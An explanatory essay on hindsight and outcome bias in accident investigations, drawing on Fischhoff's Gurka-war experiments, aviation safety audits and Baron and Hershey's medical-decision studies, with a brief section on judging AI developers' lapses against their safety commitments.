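# Hindsight and outcome bias in accident investigations, and in judgments about AI developers

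## What are hindsight bias and outcome bias, and why do they matter for accident investigations?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely, inevitable or foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Both matter in accident investigations because the people judging a decision nearly always know its result.

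An invented case shows the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. Two chemical plants have the same design. One night at each plant, a technician near the end of a long shift skips a required valve test and signs the form anyway. Both valves have passed every earlier test, and neither technician has particular reason to worry. Three weeks later, the valve at the second plant sticks and the tank behind it explodes, killing four people. Nothing happens at the first plant.

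Skipping the test was a lapse at both plants, meaning a departure from a rule, promise or good practice that does no great harm at the time. Imagine that someone reads both files and estimates how likely an explosion was at each plant, given what anyone could have known that night. The evidence in March was the same, so a higher estimate for the second plant is hindsight bias. The reader may also judge the second technician's decision more harshly, but perhaps only because of the higher estimate, since skipping a test is worse if an explosion is likely. To test whether the result also affects the judgment directly, the reader has to use the same probability for both plants. If engineers had already worked out how often an untested valve of this type sticks, and the reader accepted their figure for both plants, then still judging the second technician's decision more harshly would be outcome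 bias.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told participants the odds that the decision maker had faced. They describe two ways that knowing the outcome can affect how people evaluate a decision. It can change their estimate of how probable the outcome was, or it can change their evaluation directly, and in real life both can happen together. Distinguishing hindsight bias from outcome bias is useful because correcting someone's estimate of the odds removes hindsight bias but not outcome bias. Some researchers use the terms interchangeably, and Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, list outcome bias among the "many aliases" of hindsight bias.

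Outcome knowledge means knowing how an event turned out when judging what came before it. A foresight judgment is one made without that knowledge, from what was available at the time, and it can be about the past. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper that helped found the field, pointed out that past events can be as inscrutable as future ones to someone who doesn't know how they ended. An engineer who reads the second plant's March paperwork ten years later, without knowing that the plant blew up, is making a foresight judgment.

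### What hindsight bias consists of

Fischhoff used the term creeping determinism for people's tendency to see an outcome as having been relatively inevitable once they learn of it. In his experiments, participants who learned an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who did not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced their judgment. He distinguished this effect from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. A person can believe the future is open and still feel, after reading an accident file, that the plant had been heading for an explosion all along. Fischhoff and Beyth explained that the name refers to a tendency towards determinism that stops short of theories of historical inevitability.

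Later work has divided hindsight bias into three components, which Roese and Vohs (2012) arrange as levels in *Hindsight Bias*. The lowest level is memory distortion, a false recollection of one's own earlier forecast ("I said it would happen"). For example, a supervisor who told a colleague in February that the valves were fine now remembers having had doubts. The second level is inevitability, the belief that events could have gone only one way, given that valve and no test ("It had to happen"). The third is foreseeability, the belief that one could have predicted the outcome ("I knew it would happen"). Each level incorporates the one below it, though Roese and Vohs call the evidence for this arrangement sparse.

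The three components of hindsight bias affect people in an inquiry differently. Memory distortion comes in mostly through witnesses, because an outside investigator made no forecast before the accident and so has none to misremember. The investigator is still prone to seeing the accident as inevitable and foreseeable, and can easily go from "I would have seen it" to "they should have seen it".

It is still right to learn from an accident. Roese and Vohs distinguish between applying new knowledge to future decisions and applying it to past ones. They describe a patient who sues her physician for missing a tumour on an early X-ray that looks clear to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray on which the growth is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The later X-ray is a proper guide to the patient's treatment from now on, but a poor guide to what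 the first physician could have known. Similarly, the explosion is an excellent reason to test valves in the future, but weak evidence about how the risk looked in March.

### What an accident investigation is for

An accident investigation gathers evidence about an event, reconstructs what happened, looks for causes and usually ends in recommendations. Civil aviation has unusually explicit rules for this process. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the standards of the United Nations agency for civil aviation, requires every state to have an investigating authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, outlines the steps. The state where the accident happened normally opens the inquiry. If public attention is heightened, the investigators should publish the established facts within thirty days. They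 send a draft report to the other states involved for comment and aim to publish the final version within twelve months. The final report presents factual information, analysis, conclusions about causes and safety recommendations, in that order.

Under the rules, the sole objective of such an inquiry is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. An amendment adopted in 1994 added a provision for keeping proceedings about blame separate from the investigation. The definition of a cause includes the proviso that identifying one does not imply fault. A "contributing factor" is defined as anything whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. That wording avoids blame but leaves a lot of room for hindsight bias, because investigators who already know about the explosion have to judge whether a valve test would have made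 it less probable, and by how much.

An inquiry into liability is meant to establish whether a person or company failed in a duty and must pay or go to prison for it, so it focuses on the breach and the people responsible. At the second plant, a prosecutor would try to prove that the technician knew the rule and signed a false form. An investigator trying to prevent accidents would want to know why a tired technician could skip the test so easily, and would learn just as much from the first plant. Safety scientists often begin a preventive inquiry from local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time.

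In many countries, Roese and Vohs note, courts may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. This rule in effect requires a foresight judgment from people who are in no position to make one, because they already know the outcome.

The two aims can conflict. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed after mechanics had loaded oxygen generators into its cargo hold, killing 110 people. The editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* thought prosecutors were right to bring charges because people needed "some fear" that bad work could put them in court. Dekker replies in *Just culture* that the threat of prosecution does not stop people from making errors but does stop them from reporting errors, which would deprive a preventive inquiry of information. The aims also conflicted in a case over the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England,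 if *Warp factor* (2012), an article in the safety trade magazine SHP, is right. The prosecution presented earlier safety audits as criticisms that the companies had failed to take seriously. According to the article, the audits were generally positive and the companies did act on them, but the audits paid too little attention to day-to-day operations. The article says this was the real problem and that the investigation hid it.

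People also want things from an investigation that are not in any set of rules. The Human Diver's *What is the purpose of an investigation*, an article on diving accidents, repeats a list by Dekker that includes establishing what happened and preventing a recurrence, but also saying who crossed a line and explaining why the suffering occurred at all. People still want the last two when an investigation's mandate is prevention. Most accident researchers say they look past individual error to working conditions, yet Dekker (2002) observes that they easily slip back into looking for "bad apples" when they face an actual failure.

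### Working back from a known outcome

Whatever an investigation's purpose, it starts from a known outcome. According to *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, the usual triggers are system failures, near failures and critical incidents. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Aviation rules also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Annex 13* calls the gravest of these "serious incidents" and states that they differ from accidents "only in the result". But a near miss is still something that went wrong, and its investigators also work back from it.

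The investigator traces the explosion back through the valve and the signed form to the shift rota, the staffing budget and perhaps the board that approved it. The events themselves don't determine where to stop. Rasmussen concluded in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic rule for ending the analysis. Investigators' models of accidents also influence which causes they find, which an article from IChemE, the British-based institution of chemical engineers, sums up as "What You Look For Is What You Find".

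Investigators who look for earlier warning signs usually find some. *Insight from Hindsight* (2025), a paper on learning from incidents, reports that investigators commonly discover that parts of an incident had happened before, sometimes as nearly the same physical event with milder effects. People close to the work often recognise the causes once somebody names them. Some had been worried, while others had seen the problem so often that it seemed normal. A missed-warning-sign narrative presents such discoveries as clear signals that people failed to heed, and it may do so even when each fact in it is true.

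### Two statements that are easy to confuse

Even if most disasters were preceded by lapses, it would not follow that most lapses are followed by disasters. Accident files are good material for checking how often lapses preceded disasters. They are nearly useless for checking how often disasters follow lapses, because they leave out the lapses that came to nothing, such as the first plant's signed form. That check requires collecting lapses, including the harmless ones, and seeing what followed.

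The base rate is the share of all cases that end in disaster, with or without a lapse, such as the share of all plants that explode. The predictive value of a lapse is the share of cases with that lapse that end in disaster, which is what someone who has just discovered a skipped test wants to know. The likelihood ratio is how common the lapse is among cases that end in disaster, divided by how common it is among cases that don't. If the ratio is one, the lapse is equally common in both groups, so finding it doesn't help predict a disaster, however many disasters it preceded. Even when the ratio is high, the predictive value can be low if the disaster is rare enough.

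*A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) reviewed evidence that people often ignore a base rate unless it comes with a causal explanation, and that they accept a causal explanation of a single incident even when no general link has been established. According to an earlier paper by Dawes, when an investigator starts from an unusual consequence and looks back, its connection with an antecedent appears stronger than it is for purposes of prediction. The discrepancy grows when the investigator can choose among many possible antecedents, and grows further when the search relies on memory.

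Aviation is one of the few fields in which people have counted lapses on ordinary days. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit of a routine flight and takes notes that nobody may use against the crew. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 120-90* contrasts these audits with programmes that generate data only after an adverse event or an out-of-range reading. *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) explains that the observers classify errors by what the crew does, without considering the outcome. This is close to blind coding, which means classifying events by fixed criteria without knowing what followed them. In the paper's data, the most common result of an error was no consequence.

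By 2013 the archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that crews deliberately deviated from procedure at least once on 49 percent of the flights. This high frequency limits how well such a deviation can predict a crash. Dawes notes in a footnote to the 1999 paper that the probability of one event given another cannot exceed the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. If about half of all flights have a deviation, a flight with one can be at most about twice as likely to crash as the average flight, and only if every flight that crashed had one. A rarer, more serious kind of violation could be far more informative.

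A usable likelihood ratio needs the same definition of a lapse for accidents and for observed flights, and the available figures use different ones. Sumwalt (2012), then a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, cited a review in which deliberate non-compliance was a factor in 40 percent of accidents worldwide. That review counted only the departures from the rules that somebody afterwards judged to have played a part, while the observers behind the 49 percent noted every departure. Comparing the two percentages therefore can't show that breaking the rules makes flying slightly safer.

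The audits do show that a deliberate lapse, such as a skipped checklist, is some evidence that a crew is making other errors. Flights without deliberate non-compliance had an average of 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one instance had 3.9, and those with two or more had 7.5, although all three groups met about the same number of outside threats such as bad weather. These figures count errors, not crashes, so they don't show whether crews with more lapses are more likely to crash.

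### Why this bears on AI developers

Many companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. When a company misses a deadline or skips a step it had promised, people ask whether it would also break its word when its policy or promise required it to delay, spend or give up something substantial for safety. The small lapses found before explosions and crashes in other industries don't answer this question, because people mostly found them by starting from a disaster and looking back. To answer it, we need to know how many AI companies that commit small lapses go on to break these larger commitments, and how much more often they do so than companies that kept their small promises.

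## How much does knowing the outcome change the way earlier facts are judged?

Psychologists measure hindsight bias with two designs, described by Roese and Vohs, because an investigator who knows about the explosion at the second plant can't forget it and reread the file. In the hypothetical design, two groups read the same account, but only one learns how it ended. Both then estimate how likely that ending was, and the bias is the difference between the two groups' estimates. In the memory design, people make a forecast before an event and try to recall it afterwards. The bias is how far the recalled forecast has shifted towards what happened. The hypothetical design is closer to an outside investigator's position, and Fischhoff used it in his 1975 experiments.

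### The British–Gurka experiment

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words from a history book. It describes a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of the facts favored the British and others favored the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains, the troops suffered from heat and cold, and the officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. The passage stops before the war ends and is followed by four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one.

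Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. The Before group read only the passage. Each of the four After groups read the same passage plus a sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. The British in fact won, so three of the After groups received a false report. These three groups matter because a true report might raise estimates simply by helping readers see what the facts had pointed to all along, but a false report could not raise them that way.

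Every group then estimated the probability of all four outcomes based on the passage. These are the average estimates for 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, with 20 in each group. The last column is calculated from the averages.

| Outcome | Before group | Group told it happened | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 23.4 | 2.6 |
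| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 15.7 | 1.9 |
| Stalemate, settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 14.7 | 2.6 |

Fischhoff ran the procedure six times, using the Gurka war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Across the six runs, people were told that one of 24 outcomes had happened, and in every case they gave that outcome a higher probability than people who were told no outcome. The average gain was 10.8 percentage points and the range was 3.6 to 23.4, so the British victory in the table is the most extreme result. To save space, the paper gives the estimates for only four of the runs. Fischhoff describes the patterns as similar, but the 16 gains in those four runs average 13.5 points, which implies that the other eight averaged only about 5.4.

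The change was widespread but rarely extreme. Slightly over 70 percent of the After students gave the war's reported outcome a higher probability than the Before group's average, but only 2.1 percent of them called it certain.

### Odds and probabilities

Percentage points can mislead here, because a gain of six points is small for an outcome that started at 44 percent and large for one that started at 6 percent. Comparing odds avoids this problem. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 0.25. Fischhoff divided the odds after the report by the odds before it. The ratios ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96, so on average a report roughly doubled the odds.

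In one of the psychotherapy cases, knowing the outcome raised the probability students gave to the one they least expected from 6.3 to 12.3 percent. The increase was only six points, but it doubled the odds. In the Atlanta case, the probability of the most expected outcome rose by seven points, from 43.8 to 50.8 percent, but its odds grew by only a third.

Doubling the odds of an event nearly doubles its probability when the event is rare, but raises it by a smaller factor when the event is more likely. Multiplying the odds by 1.96 raises an estimate of 50 percent to about 66 percent, 5 percent to about 9 percent, and 1 percent to almost 2 percent. Most industrial disasters are much rarer than 1 percent. The lowest average in Fischhoff's Before groups was 6.3 percent, so we can't tell from his data whether the factor still holds for an explosion with a chance of one in ten thousand.

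There is some reason to think it would be larger. Fischhoff found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its odds grew when he told people it had happened. But part of this may be an artefact, because the groups were small and the Before group's odds are the denominator of the ratio. If a Before group's average happened to be too low, that error would make the outcome look unlikely and also make the growth in its odds look large.

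### How an ordinary fact becomes a sign

The students also rated, on a scale of one to seven, how relevant each of the passage's twelve facts had been in determining the outcome. These ratings get less attention than the probabilities, but they are closer to what an investigator does when searching a file for causes. The published ratings come from 80 Hebrew-speaking students, in groups of about 16.

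| Fact in the passage | No outcome | British victory reported | Gurka victory reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| It was hard even to find the enemy in the mountains | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
| The campaign began in November 1814 and was not glorious | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |
| The Gurkas were only some 12,000 strong | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |

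Students who knew no outcome ranked the officers' late caution eleventh of the twelve facts for relevance, while students who believed the British had won ranked it first. Presumably they took it as the point when the British learned how to fight this war, whereas students who believed the Gurkas had won saw little relevance in it. This last group judged the most relevant fact to be that the campaign "was not glorious", which had not stood out to students who knew no outcome.

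Some of the changes are hard to explain. The small size of the Gurka force is an obvious reason for a British victory, yet its rating dropped from first place to near the bottom when students heard that the British had won. With groups this small, some of the individual differences are probably noise, and Fischhoff called only some of them readily interpretable. His statistical test supports the general claim that people's judgments of a fact's relevance depended on which outcome they believed, but it doesn't establish that each difference in the table is real.

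Knowing the outcome changed the order in which people ranked the facts, but did not make the facts seem more important overall. The twelve facts averaged 4.99 without an outcome and 4.87 with a British victory. Something similar could happen with the file from the second chemical plant, which would contain the skipped valve test and the long shift, but also many passed tests and routine complaints. A reader who knows about the explosion might give the skipped test more weight and the passed tests less, without finding the whole file alarming. The facts that seemed important would then all point toward an explosion. Fischhoff cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is always crystal clear after the event, but before it is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

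### People do not notice the change

Fischhoff also tested whether students could allow for this effect, as professional investigators might say they do. In a second experiment, he gave 80 students all four events, each with a reported outcome, and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcomes averaged 9.2 points above those of the Before groups. The gap in the original experiment was 10.8 points, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant.

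The relevance ratings changed in the same way. Students told that the British had won believed they would have considered the officers' caution important even without knowing the result, while those told that the Gurkas had won believed they would have considered it irrelevant.

A third experiment came closer to the task of an inquiry, which has to decide what somebody else could have seen. In it, 94 students guessed the estimates that students at other universities had given without knowing the outcome. On average, the guesses of students who knew an outcome were 8.7 points higher than the guesses of those who didn't. The students who knew an outcome also gave more reasons for their answers. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened may make it easier to know where to look for reasons and what to accept as one.

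People misremember their own forecasts too. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had originally rated very unlikely did occur, but almost none of the events they remembered rating unlikely had occurred.

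So people lose the evidence that they were surprised, which would have given them a reason to doubt their next forecast. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warns that people who see no surprises in the past may face many in the future. *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) extended the work to judgments about the future. Participants read descriptions of scientific experiments, and those who learned a first result were more confident that further trials would repeat it than those who had only considered that result as a possibility.

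### Causal model theory

Fischhoff's explanation was that people fit an outcome into everything else they know as soon as they hear it. He also suggested that they may reason backwards from the outcome, which could hide the other ways things might have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns.

*I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) summarises causal model theory, a more detailed account that Nestler, Blank and von Collani developed later. When people learn that something has happened, they want to understand why, so they look for earlier facts that could have contributed to it. They are more likely to look for facts that fit the outcome, and they give those facts more weight than facts that don't. They then combine the facts into a causal model, a mental account of how one thing led to another. Because the outcome influenced which facts they looked for and how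 they weighed them, it follows more surely from the model than it did from the original facts. People take this as a discovery about the past, so the event seems to have been likely all along.

A reader of the second plant's file would start by looking for reasons a valve might stick. The skipped test offers one, unlike the tests that were passed. A reader of the first plant's file has nothing to explain, so they may never look for such reasons.

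Knowing an outcome can also influence what comes to mind. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which Louie told people that a company's stock had gone up or down and recorded their spontaneous thoughts about it, which disproportionately fitted the result they had heard. In a study by Carli, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending, while the others remembered something more like an ordinary date. Knowing the outcome can therefore change which facts people believe were in an account, as well as how much weight they give them.

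Roese and Vohs also present Dawes's argument for why these explanations are usually too simple. People looking ahead can see that many causes might combine to produce many different outcomes, but when they look back, they focus on the one that occurred and ask what produced it. They forget what else the same causes could have led to, and they underestimate chance.

### When the effect shrinks or reverses

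If the bias depends on finding an explanation in the earlier facts, it should disappear when those facts don't explain the outcome. Wasserman, Lempert and Hastie tested this in 1991 with a battle story like Fischhoff's. They told some readers that a downpour, unexpected in the dry season, had changed the fight. These readers showed no hindsight bias. The storm could have helped either side, so they had no reason to see the earlier facts as leading to one particular result.

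According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation for it. Von der Beck notes that if they look for an explanation and fail to find one, there is no bias. Some experiments have even found the reverse, with people judging the outcome less likely than they would have before it happened. For instance, if a plant with an excellent record and no skipped tests blew up for no apparent reason, people might say they could never have expected it, and might even judge the risk to have been lower than an engineer would have calculated beforehand.

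This suggests that the bias can grow as explanations become available, and there is a little evidence that it does. Von der Beck describes a study by Bryant and Brockway of the O.J. Simpson murder trial. Two days after the acquittal, people's estimates of how likely it had been showed no distortion. A week later, the same people thought it had been significantly more likely. Nobody recorded what they had read or watched in between, so the change may have come from news coverage, their own reflection or forgetting. If causal model theory is right, though, an accident that baffles everyone at first should begin to look foreseeable once an investigation has explained it.

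### Hindsight bias as a by-product of learning

Other studies use numbers instead of events. People estimate a set of quantities, learn the true values and then try to recall their first estimates, which they usually remember as closer to the truth than they were. The traditional explanation is anchoring, in which the true value stays in mind and pulls the recalled figure towards it. The alternative is knowledge updating, in which people who can't retrieve their old estimate work it out again using their improved knowledge.

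Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, compared these explanations in an experiment with 300 people, following a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues on country populations. Participants estimated the sugar content of various foods. One group then saw the true values for those foods, and another saw the true values for different foods. A third group saw the same numbers as the first, but labelled as the longitudes of European cities. A control group read an unrelated text. Everyone then tried to recall their original estimates, and then estimated the sugar content of some new foods.

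The numbers did not distort people's recall when they were labelled as longitudes, which is evidence against anchoring, since its effect should not depend on the label. Recall moved towards the truth both in the group that saw the values for its own foods and in the group that saw only the values for other foods. Both groups also became better at estimating the new foods, so the people who showed hindsight bias were those who had learned something about sugar.

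Updating can't be the whole explanation, because people's recalled estimates remained further from the truth than their new ones, although both should have drawn on the same improved knowledge (Kreis, 2025, *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*). When remembering, people may also take into account how inaccurate they used to be.

The people who saw only other foods never learned the answers to their original questions. Their result suggests that an engineer who has read a dozen reports about stuck valves might overestimate what a colleague without that reading could have known about a valve, even one that never failed. The sugar and population experiments did not test this, and judging the sugar in yoghurt is quite different from investigating an explosion.

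### How large and how reliable is the effect?

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found similar and fairly modest average effects. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35.

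If people's estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect small and thought the bias might be less worrying than the literature assumed. They calculated that the share of people who would decide differently because of it could be zero in some conditions, and at most 7 to 27 percent, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

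Both reviews include many studies that used almanac questions, such as the length of a river, and both found especially large effects in those studies. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Since accidents are real events with bad outcomes, 0.39 may be too high for them. But accident reports usually contain plenty of detail and a clear explanation, and both should strengthen the bias if causal model theory is correct.

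Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) closely replicated two of them. With 890 participants, they repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff told people to ignore the outcome, and found an average d of 0.60, well above the meta-analytic average. With another 608, they repeated an experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff and found 0.40.

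*Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave an effect size of d = 0.12. The printed confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly lopsided around 0.12. If the lower figure is missing a minus sign, the result is compatible with no bias. Either way, the upper end is well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found. Pinto (2024) also failed to replicate the effect.

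The two failures may come from one project, perhaps even with some of the same data, so it would be a mistake to count them separately against the one success. Seda's team and Pinto both added the same unusual question, whether symptoms of depression affect the bias, and they report their main result in almost identical words.

The size of the Brazilian sample is unlikely to explain the result. If Seda's team used Fischhoff's five groups, each had about 86 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect a true effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time, and one of 0.39 about 72% of the time. It is therefore very unlikely that every comparison would miss a large effect.

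Differences between populations or translations are a more plausible explanation. *Hindsight Bias Around the World* (Pohl, Bender and Lachmann, 2002) describes an online experiment with 225 people from four continents. Every sample showed a similarly large bias except the German and Dutch participants, who showed none. The researchers suspected that peculiarities of the material and of those participants were responsible. In a small follow-up in China and Germany, they asked people how surprising the answers were, and found that only the less surprising items had produced the bias. An outcome that seems natural to students in one country may puzzle readers in another, and people who can't make sense of an outcome shouldn't show much bias. But there is no direct evidence that this happened in Brazil.

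Fischhoff's own figures suggest another possibility, that the Gurka passage is unreliable. In his second experiment, reporting an outcome of the Gurka war raised its judged probability by only about one percentage point on average, and for two of the four outcomes the probability fell. Nearly all of the 9.2 points came from the Atlanta case and the two psychotherapy cases. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for the weaker Gurka results other than sampling error. He may have been right, but a replication that relied heavily on this passage could fail without contradicting what he found with it under the same instructions.

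Some specialists have become more cautious about how general hindsight bias is. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) studied 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, meaning they had recorded their predictions and planned analyses before seeing the results. This should have protected them from thinking afterwards that they had expected their results all along. But preregistration was unrelated to how expected the results seemed to them (correlation −0.01). That could mean preregistration doesn't prevent the bias, or that there was little bias to prevent. The team concludes, in a passage quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated".

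The disagreement is mostly about where the bias occurs and how strong it is. Neither an average from students reading short passages nor Fischhoff's doubling of the odds can settle that for accident investigations. But the experiments give good reason to expect some bias when people know the outcome, have a detailed file and can easily explain the outcome by the facts in the file.

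## When is it a mistake to judge a decision by how it turned out?

Judging a decision by its result is a mistake when the person judging already knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew, because the result then adds no information about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey set up this situation in five experiments. They told people the odds and the result, then asked them to evaluate the decision or the person who made it.

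### Judging decisions with known odds

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

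The other cases included a liver operation and several choices about diagnostic tests. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. They gave both versions the same rating in almost half of the comparisons, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the effect.

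Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had also rated the successful decisions higher.

Someone reading a medical case may suspect that the physician knew more than the text reveals. The third experiment ruled this out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated choices, such as taking an 80 percent chance of $300 instead of a certain $200, on a scale from −30 to 30. That choice averaged 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Ratings also depended on how the rejected option would have turned out. Taking the certain $200 averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

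The second experiment, with 41 people, examined a possible explanation, which was that a death on the operating table may draw attention to the arguments against operating. In a similar way, a reported British victory made the officers' late caution seem relevant to Fischhoff's students. People's ratings of the arguments fitted this explanation when a physician had chosen the operation, but not when the patient had. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference.

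One case in that experiment resembles the skipped valve test. A woman has a 5 percent chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20 percent. Even a positive X-ray would raise the chance to only about 17 percent, so the physician is right to skip the X-ray. People rated this decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. The fourth experiment repeated the case with 29 people and found a gap of only half a point, so the size of the first gap is unreliable.

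The fourth experiment also asked people to predict each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if to help patients choose a doctor. The instructions explained that somebody else performed the operations and that the physician knew no more than the reader did. The analysis left out anyone who thought outcomes should count, but predictions were still 3.4 points higher after good outcomes than after bad ones. The difference is small, but it shows that people let chance results affect their predictions of a physician's competence.

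In the first four experiments, people saw both versions of a case. In the fifth, 111 students each saw only one result. They imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards, where a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In one condition, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, but less sense after a red one. Participants still favored the student who had made the worse decision. When the other student had switched after a red card and won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. When the student had switched after a black card and lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less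 willing.

### A larger replication

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people. Each person read one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including one about the death rate, before giving a rating. The table compares the average ratings in the two studies.

| Who chose the heart operation | Study | Success | Failure | Difference |
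|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the replication, the effect was d = 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random reader of the success would rate the physician's decision higher than a random reader of the failure would about 78 times in 100, and the patient's decision about 71 times in 100. Both figures are well above the 61 in 100 for the average hindsight effect, but they come from a single story that may produce an unusually large effect.

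The average rating stayed slightly above zero even after a death, so on the whole people did not condemn the decision. But they disagreed about it much more than when the patient lived, especially if a physician had made it. The study had no group that read the case without learning the outcome, so it can't show how much of the difference in ratings was credit for success and how much was blame for failure.

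Only 44 people said that outcomes definitely or probably should not count. They showed the bias too (d = 0.64), though the confidence interval is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count. The average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost the opposite of what the students had said in 1988. People answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. If they weren't, the replication mostly shows people following a mistaken principle, and only the 44 went against a sound one they held.

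Aiyer and colleagues also found that people rated the decision maker as more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 against 5.51 on a scale from 1 to 7). So judging a decision more harshly doesn't always mean seeing the decision maker as more responsible for it.

### Actor, judge and joint information

Baron and Hershey divide information by who has it. Actor information is known only to the decision maker at the time, judge information only to the person evaluating the decision, and joint information to both. Judge information usually includes the outcome. In the experiments, the odds were joint information and the outcome was judge information. There was no actor information, so the evaluator could learn nothing from the outcome about what the decision maker had known.

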